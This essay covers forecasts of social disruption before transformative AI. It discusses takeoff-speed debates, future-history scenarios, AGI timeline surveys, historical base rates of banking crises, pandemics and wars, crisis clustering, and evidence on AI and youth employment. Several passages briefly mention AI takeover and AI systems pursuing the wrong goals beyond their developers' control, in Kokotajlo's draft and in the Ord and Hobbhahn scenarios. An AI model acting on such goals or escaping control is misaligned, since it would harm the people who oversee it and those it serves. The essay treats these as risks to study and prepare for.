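# Social disruption in the years before transformative AI: forecasts and preparedness

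## Why would the years before transformative AI be unusually disrupted?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that could do most paid work cheaply enough for firms to use it would qualify. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive. Some researchers expect a series of large upheavals in the years before it does.

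The argument for unusual disruption has two parts. First, pandemics, wars and financial crashes will keep happening regardless of progress in AI, and several will occur if transformative AI takes long enough to arrive. Second, AI that is still well short of transformative may cause further upheavals by displacing workers, helping attackers or failing where people rely on it. The first part is close to certain, but it doesn't explain why these years would be worse than others. That depends on the disruption AI adds, or on both kinds of disruption happening at once.

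A shock is a sudden event that harms or disrupts a large part of a society, such as the financial crash of 2008 or the COVID-19 pandemic. A crisis is a period in which a government or organisation must make important decisions faster than its normal procedures allow, as health ministries had to in March 2020. Either can occur without the other. A ministry may have nothing urgent to decide after a distant shock, and a small firm can face a crisis because its founder resigned. Social disruption is damage to employment, public order, institutions or essential services that is widespread enough to change the way many people live. An example is US unemployment in the early 1930s, when about a quarter of the workforce had no job.

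Forecasts of such events usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events happened in comparable past periods. Five banking crises in a century, for example, give a base rate of one every twenty years. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event assuming that something else happens. A forecaster might put the chance of mass layoffs at 30% if AI progress is rapid, without estimating how likely rapid progress is. Superforecasters are people whose forecasts in past tournaments were measured as unusually accurate, such as someone who beat most other entrants over several years of questions about elections and wars.

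### Gradual and sudden takeoff

The argument took its present form in a dispute about "takeoff", the transition from weak AI systems to ones far more capable than people. In a sudden takeoff, AI has little effect on the world until one project crosses a threshold and gains an overwhelming lead. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Under his proposed test, takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval.

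Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. On Christiano's gradual path, at least four years of record world economic growth therefore come before the first year in which output doubles.

Christiano's case has two premises: a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and a worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as large an impact. If both hold, the worse version will arrive first and change the world before the good one exists. Christiano thought the history of technology mostly fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

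The best counter-argument Christiano knew was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. If the AI that comes just before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) is as useless for science as a chimpanzee, little will change until AGI arrives. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers will train their weaker systems to be useful. He gave a similar answer to the argument from self-improvement, saying that weaker systems would also improve themselves, but earlier and more slowly.

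Economic history does not fully support Christiano, though the evidence for possible sudden jumps is very old and thin. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, searched estimates of past world output for sudden doublings that Christiano's test excludes. He found a likely one around the beginning of agriculture, in about 9000 BC, where the records are sparse. Output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300, without having doubled in the 1,200 years before. Kokotajlo did not count this as a true case, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200, and he noted that it had declined between 1100 and 1300.

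The debate did not end in agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the sudden view, went through the post in 2021 and called Christiano's phrasing disingenuous where it says that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact, sooner. Christiano himself still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

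A more gradual transition to transformative AI matters for social disruption because society lives through more of it before the end point. Christiano pictured people making decisions about AGI in a world where everything was "already going crazy", while his opponents pictured one that looked much like 2018. The usual label, "slow takeoff", hides this difference. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that readers will take the label to mean that transformative AI arrives later. The terms "gradual" and "sudden" avoid the confusion.

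### From an argument to a picture

Christiano gave almost no detail about what the turbulent years would look like. Kokotajlo tried to give some in *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a future history he wrote one year at a time, treating each finished year as fact before starting the next. In its 2026, AI assistants do useful work, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots and the stock market is going wild, but world growth has not sped up. The disruption is political. AI-tuned propaganda sorts people into separate internets, Western governments are gridlocked, and people call it a miracle that the United States is not in a civil war. Kokotajlo later disclosed that an AI takeover happens in his unfinished draft for 2027. His story therefore has plenty of disruption before the takeover, but it does not meet Christiano's condition because no four-year doubling comes first.

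Others have since checked the essay's predictions against events. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and counted 19 as totally correct. Accuracy fell each year, from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of sixteen for 2024. For *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the whole essay with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had foreseen AI agents, the American-Chinese fight over chips, and the shift from making models bigger to running them for longer. He had expected new chip factories sooner than they came. On mass AI propaganda he conceded that he had "basically missed", though he added that nobody outside the platforms and the bot farms can measure the effect well. The technical predictions did better than the social ones, which is a problem for the claim of disruption because it depends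 on the social predictions.

Hobbhahn's *The next decades might be wild* (2022) illustrates both parts of the claim in a single story, which assumes that the computing power for transformative AI becomes available around 2036. Before 2030, a hedge fund's trading system destroys a large pension fund, and hospitals and banks cannot keep out AI-written attacks. Understaffed officials deal with scams, liability disputes and privacy complaints one after another and never pass any foundational law. A pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 and several international conflicts follow in the 2030s. Someone also uses a stolen drug-design model to make a pathogen, which kills about 1,000 people after its release at Dubai's airport. None of these events slows AI development, and a week later the news is covering other topics.

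Hobbhahn had low confidence in the details of his story, which leaves large parts of life unchanged. In its version of 2030, many people carry on as if nothing had happened. But he argued that if AI can do 10% of economic tasks in 2030 and 50% in 2040, we should expect wild consequences by default and a smooth transition only as an exception. In April 2023 he added that his dates were too late and that many events he had placed in the 2030s would probably happen before 2030. His expectation of wild consequences rests on a judgement about how societies respond to fast change, which the story illustrates but does not test.

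Rapid technological progress could cause this disruption. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to pack a century of technological progress into less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. The first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project started, the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to choose his response to Khrushchev's ultimatum.

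The years before transformative AI could be unusually disrupted because technology would speed up while human thought, negotiation and official schedules would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to technology advancing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As a real example of institutional delay, they note that American regulators held a key meeting on a COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice.

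They are writing about the explosion itself, so their numbers don't apply to the years before it. But the mechanism can also operate at lower speeds. If technology moved at twice its usual pace, a law that took three years to pass would take effect after six years' worth of ordinary change. The amount of harm depends on whether institutions can speed up. They sometimes can, as in the same pandemic, when vaccines reached the public within a year.

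### Why the order of AI's effects matters

Gradual change exposes a society to more of the transition, but does not necessarily do more damage. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that much depends on which effects come first. Early changes alter who holds power, what the public thinks of AI and which tools are available when the next change arrives.

They sketch three paths. In the first, a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets AI systems rapidly improve AI itself, and extremely advanced systems then appear in a world much like the present one. This path has no years of AI-caused disruption, so work on preparing for them would have been better spent on making the advanced systems safe.

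In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents drive growth across many sectors while large numbers of people lose their jobs and a few become enormously rich. Governments may fall behind industry, and quite different groups may be in power by the time AGI arrives. The case for disruption looks strongest in this scenario, but Forethought says it could also go well, with society getting richer and learning by trial and error to handle autonomous AI.

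On the "epistemics first" path, AI initially changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. This could leave many people misled by their own AI assistants. It could also let people avoid large unforced errors, in which case a gradual transition would leave the world better prepared for later shocks than it is today.

Forethought doubts the silent path for reasons close to Christiano's: technology seldom advances in large jumps, and current systems already seem close to ones that could drive important changes. Its researchers add that only people living before the first transformation can influence it, whereas later people can work on later transformations. They give no probabilities for the three paths, so the essay supports taking early disruption seriously but doesn't show how likely it is.

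### How long the period may last

The longer it takes for transformative AI to arrive, the more time there is for ordinary shocks to occur first. If a certain kind of shock happens once every ten years on average, independently of everything else, the chance of at least one is about 18% over two years, 70% over twelve and 91% over twenty-four. Current forecasts for advanced AI cover that whole range of years.

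The slowest of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave that an 80% chance.

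The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", which is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median earlier, from late 2029, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly shorter timelines again, with somewhat more confidence, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This was still the project's latest timelines update at the start of October.

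Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on catastrophic risk, gives a forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His threshold is AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and is powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI, if the panel agrees on it before 2100 | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
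| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | 2047 | – |
| Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | – |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports (Forethought) | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord (Forethought) | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |

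The forecasts cover different milestones, so the gaps between their medians somewhat overstate the disagreement. An automated coder could exist well before the economy changes much, and AI might transform society without meeting LEAP's demanding definition of AGI. The LEAP median of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives at some point. The LEAP experts give that an 80% chance, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% (80% × 50%).

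Ord advises planning for the whole range of timelines instead of choosing between the medians. Well-informed people have disagreed for years, and each is unsure. Even Kokotajlo, whom many people associate with very short timelines, puts about a 28% chance on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. Ord does not expect the uncertainty to clear up in time to act on it. He compares an official who picks a convenient date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

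A transition in 2028 would probably involve the same American president, leading companies and main technologies as today. By 2035, Ord suggests, an investment bubble may have burst and put some leading AI companies out of business, China may have invaded Taiwan, and AI may have pushed unemployment into double digits. He points out that the past nine years included a pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine.

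Short and long waits would therefore be disruptive for different reasons. A short wait leaves little time for ordinary shocks but concentrates the changes from AI. It also fits badly with Christiano's version of the argument. For transformative AI to arrive in 2028 after a four-year doubling of world output, that doubling would already have to be well under way, and growth is nowhere near the 19% a year this requires. A long wait will almost certainly include several ordinary shocks, but it gives people more time to adapt to AI, which is roughly what those who regard AI as a "normal technology" expect.

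LEAP's forecasts lean towards a long period before AGI, with large effects along the way. On average, its experts put a 70% chance on AI having had at least the impact of electricity by 2040, but their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The two questions measure different things, and a large impact can be peaceful, but the panel clearly expects the world to change before AGI appears.

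Whether the years before transformative AI deserve special preparation depends on three things: how many large shocks are likely, with and without AI; whether anyone can foresee them early enough to act; and what a government or an organisation can usefully do without knowing which shock is coming. The last question matters more if the "hinges and crises" argument is right that much of the outcome is decided during crises.

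## How many large shocks should we expect even without AI?

The expected number of shocks depends mostly on how much damage an event must do to count as one. Banking crises have averaged almost three a year worldwide since 1970, while a pandemic as intense as the 1918 influenza may come only once in several centuries. Historical records give usable rates for banking crises, pandemics and wars, but much less reliable ones for unrest. These rates cover the whole world, so the risk to any single country is lower.

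### Base rates and thresholds

*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) lists 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. An episode normally counts if a country's banking system shows serious distress and the government responds with at least three of six measures, such as nationalising major banks or emergency lending worth at least 5% of the banks' deposits and foreign liabilities. Very large losses count even without such a response. Other datasets, including one by Schularick and Taylor, cover fewer countries and date some crises differently.

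This threshold excludes events that many people would call crises. Three American banks that together held $367 billion in deposits failed in 2023, but emergency lending peaked at about 1% of the banking system's liabilities. Credit Suisse held 14.2% of Swiss banking assets when it collapsed the same year. The Swiss central bank's support reached 4.5% of the system's liabilities, and even passing 5% would not by itself have met the threshold.

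Most of the 164 crises did little harm outside their own region. Someone worried about worldwide effects might count waves of crises instead. Laeven and Valencia identify five: Latin America in the early 1980s, the aftermath of the Soviet breakup, the "Tequila" crisis that began in Mexico, the Asian crisis, and the 2008 financial crisis. That is about one wave every 11 years. Only the 2008 wave hit many rich countries.

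*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) uses records of 395 outbreaks between 1600 and 1945. It measures intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population, and estimates the present risk by combining the historical distribution of intensities with the number of outbreaks from 2000 to 2019. By this estimate, an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 was in its first 72 weeks would occur about once every 59 years, and one like the 1918 influenza about once every 400. COVID-19 would have killed more people without lockdowns and other controls. If it had killed eight times as many, an epidemic of that intensity would be expected once every 209 years.

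Other methods give higher estimates of the risk of the worst pandemics. *Pandemic risk* cites an insurance model in which influenza on the 1918 scale has a 0.5% to 1% chance each year, two to four times the rate that Marani and colleagues found. *Global health 2050* uses a much lower threshold for severity and counts at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between 1918 and COVID-19, or roughly one every 17 years. All six were far less deadly than COVID-19.

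*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyses 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. Wars in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths each, began about once every 6.2 years up to 1939 and once every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset's model implies a war as deadly as the Second World War about once every 161 years. The analysis excludes civil wars, which were about three times as numerous.

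Counts of ongoing conflicts are much higher because they include civil wars and count a long war again every year. *UCDP* (2026), from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, lists 65 conflicts in 2025 with a state on at least one side. Of these, only 13 caused 1,000 or more battle deaths that year, and eight were between states. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for about 62% of all battle deaths.

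Unrest is harder to put on the same scale. *Violent Political Protest* (Svensson, Schaftenaar and Allansson, 2022) presents a dataset of protests against states from 1989 to 2019 that caused at least 25 casualties in a year. It would therefore exclude a nonviolent general strike that closed a country's ports and hospitals. How often instability occurs is a separate question from whether statistical models can predict which countries are about to become unstable.

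Very large wars and epidemics are not much rarer than typical ones. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, Clauset's estimates imply that the probability of exceeding a given size is proportional to that size raised to the power −0.53. Wars above a threshold ten times higher are therefore only about 3.4 times as rare. The corresponding exponent for severe epidemics is −0.71, so a tenfold increase in intensity makes them about five times as rare.

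Average harm is therefore a poor guide, because a single event can dominate it. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises an estimate of 3.3 million outbreak deaths in an average year because the 1918 influenza alone raises the figure almost tenfold.

### From a rate to a probability

Suppose shocks arrive at an average rate of r a year, and we want the chance of at least one in T years. Divide the T years into n short intervals, each with a chance of about rT/n of containing a shock. If what happens in one interval does not affect the others, the chance of no shock is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rT), so the chance of at least one shock is 1 − exp(−rT).

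On the same assumptions, the number of shocks follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is m = rT, the chance of exactly k shocks is exp(−m) × mᵏ / k!. The rates for independent kinds of shock can be added together.

For example, if five independent kinds of shock each arrive once a decade on average, we should expect 2.5 shocks in five years. The chance of at least one is 92%, and the chance of three or more is 46%. Halving every rate lowers those chances to 71% and 13%, so an error in the rates affects the chance of several shocks much more than the chance of at least one.

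The historical rates allow the same calculation for three kinds of shock. The table below uses low, middle and high thresholds, and periods of two, twelve and twenty-four years, which correspond roughly to the forecasts of 2028, 2038 and 2050 for advanced AI. It treats the three kinds of shock as independent and their rates as constant.

| | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
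| Banking | Any systemic crisis: 2.9 a year | A regional or global wave: once in 11 years | A global crisis like 2008: once in 56 years |
| Pandemics | Any global outbreak: once in 17 years | As intense as COVID-19: once in 59 years | As intense as 1918: once in 400 years |
| Wars between states | 1,000 battle deaths: once in 1.9 years | 26,625 battle deaths: once in 12.8 years | The Second World War: once in 161 years |
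| Expected shocks in five years | 17.6 | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| At least one in 2 years | over 99% | 31% | 5% |
| At least one in 12 years | over 99% | 89% | 27% |
| At least one in 24 years | over 99% | 99% | 47% |

The expected number of shocks in five years varies more than a hundredfold depending on the threshold. The middle column is closest to what most people mean by a large shock, and it shows fewer shocks than the illustration with five kinds of shock. Adding civil wars, natural disasters and major cyberattacks to the list would raise every figure.

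The numbers in the right-hand column are much less certain than they look. A single global banking crisis in 56 years is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate between once a decade and once in about 2,200 years. For the highest thresholds, we can rule out a shock every year based on the historical record, but little else.

### Clustering

Shocks cluster when they arrive close together more often than independent events would, as banking crises clearly do. At 2.9 a year, about 18 crises should have begun from 2020 to 2025, but Laeven and Valencia list only two, in Vietnam and Sri Lanka, both borderline. If crises arrived independently at a constant rate, the chance of two or fewer in those six years would be about four in a million.

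So either the rate has fallen or crises come in waves, and probably both. Laeven and Valencia argue that banking crises seldom stay within one country because countries share global or regional shocks, panic spreads between similar economies, and banks lend across borders.

Wars between states don't show the same pattern. Clauset tested the gaps between their starting dates and could not reject the independent, constant-rate model. Chance alone could have produced even the run of ten large wars that began between 1914 and 1939. When he simulated history from a constant-rate model, a run at least that dense appeared in about 11% of the simulations. However, his data include only 95 wars, too few to rule out moderate clustering.

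To show how clustering affects the odds, we can keep the average at 2.5 shocks in five years and double the variance, an assumption made only for illustration. The variance of a Poisson distribution always equals its mean, so we use a negative binomial distribution instead. This distribution can arise when the underlying rate changes from one five-year period to the next, so that some periods are calm and others dangerous.

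| Shocks in five years | Independent | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 18% |
| Three or more | 46% | 41% |
| Six or more | 4% | 10% |
| Eight or more | 0.4% | 3.4% |

Clustering makes both quiet periods and very bad ones more likely, but slightly lowers the chance of three or more shocks. A government that could cope with up to five shocks in five years would be overwhelmed in 4% of five-year periods without clustering and 10% with it, even though the average number of shocks is the same.

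The top of the range matters more to a planner than the average does, because that is where emergency resources run out. A hospital bed or an emergency fund cannot serve two disasters at once, and neighbours who would otherwise send help may be in trouble themselves. Clustering also makes the recent past a less reliable guide to risk. Under the clustered model, almost 20% of five-year periods contain no shock, and a finance ministry might conclude from such a period that it can safely cut its reserves.

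### How one crisis leads to another

*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed account of why different kinds of shocks might happen together. It defines a global polycrisis as crises in several global systems, such as finance, food, energy and health, becoming causally entangled in a way that significantly worsens humanity's prospects. It uses "crisis" to mean a sudden event or series of events that harms many people, which is closer to a shock than to a period of hurried decisions. Under this definition, the Cuban Missile Crisis created only the risk of a crisis.

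In their model, a crisis needs a slow-moving stress and a fast-moving trigger. Before the 2008 crisis, the stresses included growing trade in opaque securities backed by overvalued housing, and cross-holdings of those securities that tied large banks together. The trigger was the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Stresses accumulate over years or decades and are often somewhat predictable, but triggers usually aren't. As stresses build up, smaller triggers can set off a crisis.

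Crises then spread between systems in three ways. Several systems may share a stress, as when an ageing population puts pressure on both hospitals and the economy. A crisis in one system may set off a crisis in another, which Lawrence and colleagues call a domino effect. Two crises may also make each other worse in a feedback loop. For example, a pandemic may overwhelm hospitals, and their failure then worsens the pandemic.

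The fall in oil prices that began in late 2014 badly damaged oil-producing economies and, in turn, their banks. Systemic banking crises began in Angola, Azerbaijan and Chad in 2015. A forecast that treated such crises as independent would underestimate how often several countries have one in the same year.

In 2020, many people feared a longer chain of crises, and part of it did occur. Lawrence and colleagues argue that governments' emergency spending during COVID-19 triggered inflation, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the resulting sanctions then set off energy and food crises. But the expected wave of banking crises never came. Laeven and Valencia credit prompt government support and stronger banks. The banks were stronger partly because of reforms after the 2008 crisis, so in this case an earlier crisis made a later one less likely.

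That outcome supports one of the main criticisms of the polycrisis idea. In *Are we headed toward a “polycrisis”?*, Drezner (2023) asked whether the term means anything. He also cited the economist Noah Smith's point that the world economy and political system have many mechanisms that counteract shocks. Resilience quotes this passage to attack it. Drezner noted that the supply problems and inflation of the previous two years already appeared to be easing.

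Other critics object to the concept itself. Unpopular Front's *Have you heard about "the polycrisis," yet?* compares the word to "a fancy way to say 'lotta stuff going on!'" Some point out that crises have always overlapped, so the present needs no new name. *The polycrisis and the uncertainty possibility space* argues that Lawrence and colleagues underestimate the politics involved, because anyone who declares a polycrisis also promotes particular values and a programme of action.

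Lawrence and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They agree that the word is of little use if it covers any coincidence of bad events, so their definition requires causal links. They are certain that today's crises are connected, but concede that "exactly how remains unclear". Homer-Dixon defends the idea on a web page as a reason to investigate how crises interact. That is a reasonable case for doing the research, but it doesn't show that the theory is right.

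One testable implication of the theory is that shocks of different kinds should coincide more often than they would by chance. *Dynamics of the polycrisis* (Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues, 2025) tests this using a database of climate, conflict, economic, ecological, geophysical and technological shocks in 175 countries from 1970 to 2019. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's announcement of the study, *Shocks and polycrises* (2025), reports that the clustering was statistically significant. Climate, conflict and technological shocks were an especially frequent combination.

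The timing fits the theory less well. According to the study's abstract, shocks coincided more and more often until about 2000, after which the trend levelled off or declined in every region. (One of the study's researchers, in a summary for KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, writes that coincidences kept rising in Asia.) Yet Lawrence and colleagues attribute the present polycrisis largely to growing connections between systems, and those connections kept growing after 2000. By their own figures, container traffic through the world's ports more than tripled after that year.

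Their defenders could reply that the data stop in 2019, just before the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine. Coincidence is also weak evidence of causation. A poor and badly governed country may suffer floods, fighting and industrial accidents without any of them causing the others. Lawrence and colleagues would call poor government a common stress, but a planner would respond to it differently than to shocks that set each other off. The evidence that shocks cluster is good, at least for banking crises and for shocks within the same country, but the evidence that they are entangled worldwide and becoming more so is weak.

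### Would pressures from AI peak together?

Lawrence and colleagues include AI among the changes now under way in global systems, with unclear effects on jobs, decision-making and security. In 2025, Hobbhahn described a much more extreme version of a common stress, in a scenario he calls "catastrophe through chaos". He had previously expected a catastrophe to have an identifiable main cause, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. He now thought it more likely that many problems would become acute at about the same time, and that an unfortunate series of events would then lead to catastrophe.

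The scenario starts when transformative AI exists and developers are moving towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human expert. Hobbhahn expects this stage to last six months to three years. At least three developers are within six months of one another, so none feels able to stop. Governments want the economic and strategic benefits, and armed forces fear that a rival will reach superintelligence first. Developers can control their current systems well enough to make them very valuable, but have no reliable way to control the next generation.

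Many separate dangers then become serious possibilities almost at once, because they all depend on how capable AI is. Hobbhahn places this point roughly where the best AI makes a person ten times as productive in almost any job. He compares the atmosphere to Cold War tension combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War. Everyone knows that something could go wrong at any moment, and each participant blames the others for the race. He concludes that nobody can predict which danger will materialise first.

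A common cause would produce clustering even if it didn't raise each rate very far, as long as the rates rose together. With the five kinds of shock above, each arriving once a decade, the chance of three or more shocks in an ordinary two-year period is 8%. If AI tripled all five rates for those two years, the chance would be 58%.

The scenario is Hobbhahn's median picture of a catastrophe, and he also finds it plausible that AI goes well. He gives no probabilities, and his argument depends on several assumptions all holding, including a close race, weak regulation and no sudden leap to superintelligence. The scenario also peaks after transformative AI arrives. For the years before that, it supports the weaker claim that planners should not treat AI's various effects as independent risks if they all grow with its capability.

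### Have shocks become more frequent?

Banking crises have become rarer since 2020. The capital and liquidity rules introduced after 2008 could plausibly have produced a lasting improvement, but the six quiet years may also be a gap between waves. A similar lull in the mid-2000s ended with the worst wave in the dataset.

Better records can easily make the danger from pandemics seem to be rising. *Pandemic Risk Management for Public Health Care Schemes* finds that the number of recorded pandemics per century doubled over the past 300 years, from two to four. Lawrence and colleagues cite the outbreaks from SARS in 2002 to mpox and Marburg virus as a sign of acceleration, but several of those outbreaks would probably have gone unnoticed or unnamed in the eighteenth century.

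Marani and colleagues found that the yearly number of epidemics varied ninefold over the centuries. They estimate that an epidemic like that of 1918 would have occurred once every 91 years on average at the rates of the time, but only once every 400 years at today's. They warn that changes in monitoring affect the older part of the record. They also cite research showing that new diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000, partly because of environmental change. If the current rate of emergence tripled, the average interval between 1918-scale epidemics would shrink to about 127 years, and the chance of experiencing an epidemic as intense as an uncontrolled COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime would rise from 38% to 76%.

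The case for a recent increase is strongest for armed conflict. Uppsala recorded 65 conflicts in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to four in 2024 and eight in 2025. Some of this increase reflects how researchers count, since one country can be involved in several conflicts at once. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) places the 65 conflicts in only 35 countries, and DW notes that Israel was a party to several of them.

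Death tolls also change as more information arrives. *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, 2025) discusses how limited data make it hard to tell civilian deaths from those of combatants, and puts total deaths from organised violence in 2024 at almost 160,000. A year later, OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) gave 187,000 for the same year. Deaths in 2025 came to about 244,600, which is 53% above the earlier estimate for 2024 and 31% above the later one. Either increase is too large to dismiss as better reporting, especially given the massacres in Sudan and about 94,700 deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

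It is much harder to establish whether the long-run risk of large wars has changed. Clauset's simulations show that the relative scarcity of large wars after 1940 could easily be due to chance. He calculated that the pattern would have to continue for about another century before researchers could statistically distinguish it from a constant risk. The recent rise in conflicts between states has lasted two years, which is too short to show that the long-run risk has increased.

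## Could AI cause an economic or political shock before it is transformative?

AI contributed almost nothing to the historical rates of banking crises, pandemics and wars. It could add new shocks by putting many people out of work at once, setting off a financial crash, or making people angry enough to riot or vote for drastic change. A crash seems the most likely of these in the next few years, because it could happen whether AI succeeds or disappoints. The evidence for mass unemployment is much weaker, although young workers in some occupations are clearly having trouble.

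### From automated tasks to unemployment

AI automates tasks, and most jobs consist of many tasks. Automation causes unemployment only if firms use it to employ fewer people rather than produce more, and displaced workers can't quickly find other work.

How many people firms employ depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose AI reduces the labour needed for a tax return by 20%, and the price also falls by 20%. Employment is then multiplied by 0.8^(1−ε), where ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε is 0.5, employment falls by about 11%. If ε is 1, it stays the same, and if ε is 2, it rises by 25%.

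Speed matters because unemployment depends on how many people are looking for work at the same time. The extra unemployment is roughly the share of workers displaced each year multiplied by the years they take to find new jobs. If AI eliminates 10% of jobs over 20 years, it displaces 0.5% of workers a year. If they take six months to find work, unemployment rises by only 0.25 percentage points. If the same jobs disappear within two years, it rises by 2.5 points. The search would probably take longer in that case, because more people would be applying for the same vacancies. If it took a year, unemployment would rise by 5 points, about as much as it did in the United States during the 2008 financial crisis.

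Laid-off workers take longer to find new jobs when many jobs in the same occupation disappear at once. An accountant whose employer automates her work can apply to another accounting firm. If every accounting firm automates that work within a year, she and her former colleagues have to change occupations.

### What has happened to young workers

American payroll records show no mass displacement so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Employment in this sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

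Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89% of its starting level instead of 110%), compared with a shortfall of 15% in the data for July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing many more, and the declines occurred mainly where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

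Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for education and is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic.

The main rival explanation is remote work. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) uses records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Occupations that people can do from home are largely the ones exposed to AI (rank correlation 0.77). Considered separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in either kind of exposure predicts that the junior share of new hires will be about 5 percentage points lower by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler estimate both effects together, the effect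 of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Remote work could plausibly have this effect because beginners need supervision and learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues. Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than similar firms that had not.

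The two teams disagree directly, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work. However, Brynjolfsson's team counts jobs at American firms, while the other team measures the junior share of hires in four countries. The timing is a problem for both explanations. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, and ChatGPT cannot have caused a decline that started months before its release. But the gap in the payroll data was still widening in mid-2026, long after the sudden move to remote work. Both explanations could be true if remote work first split junior jobs into routine digital tasks, which AI then took over.

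Other evidence mostly suggests that AI has played a small role. The New York Fed notes that youth unemployment began rising before AI spread widely. According to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*, only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, after graduates had been losing ground for years. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

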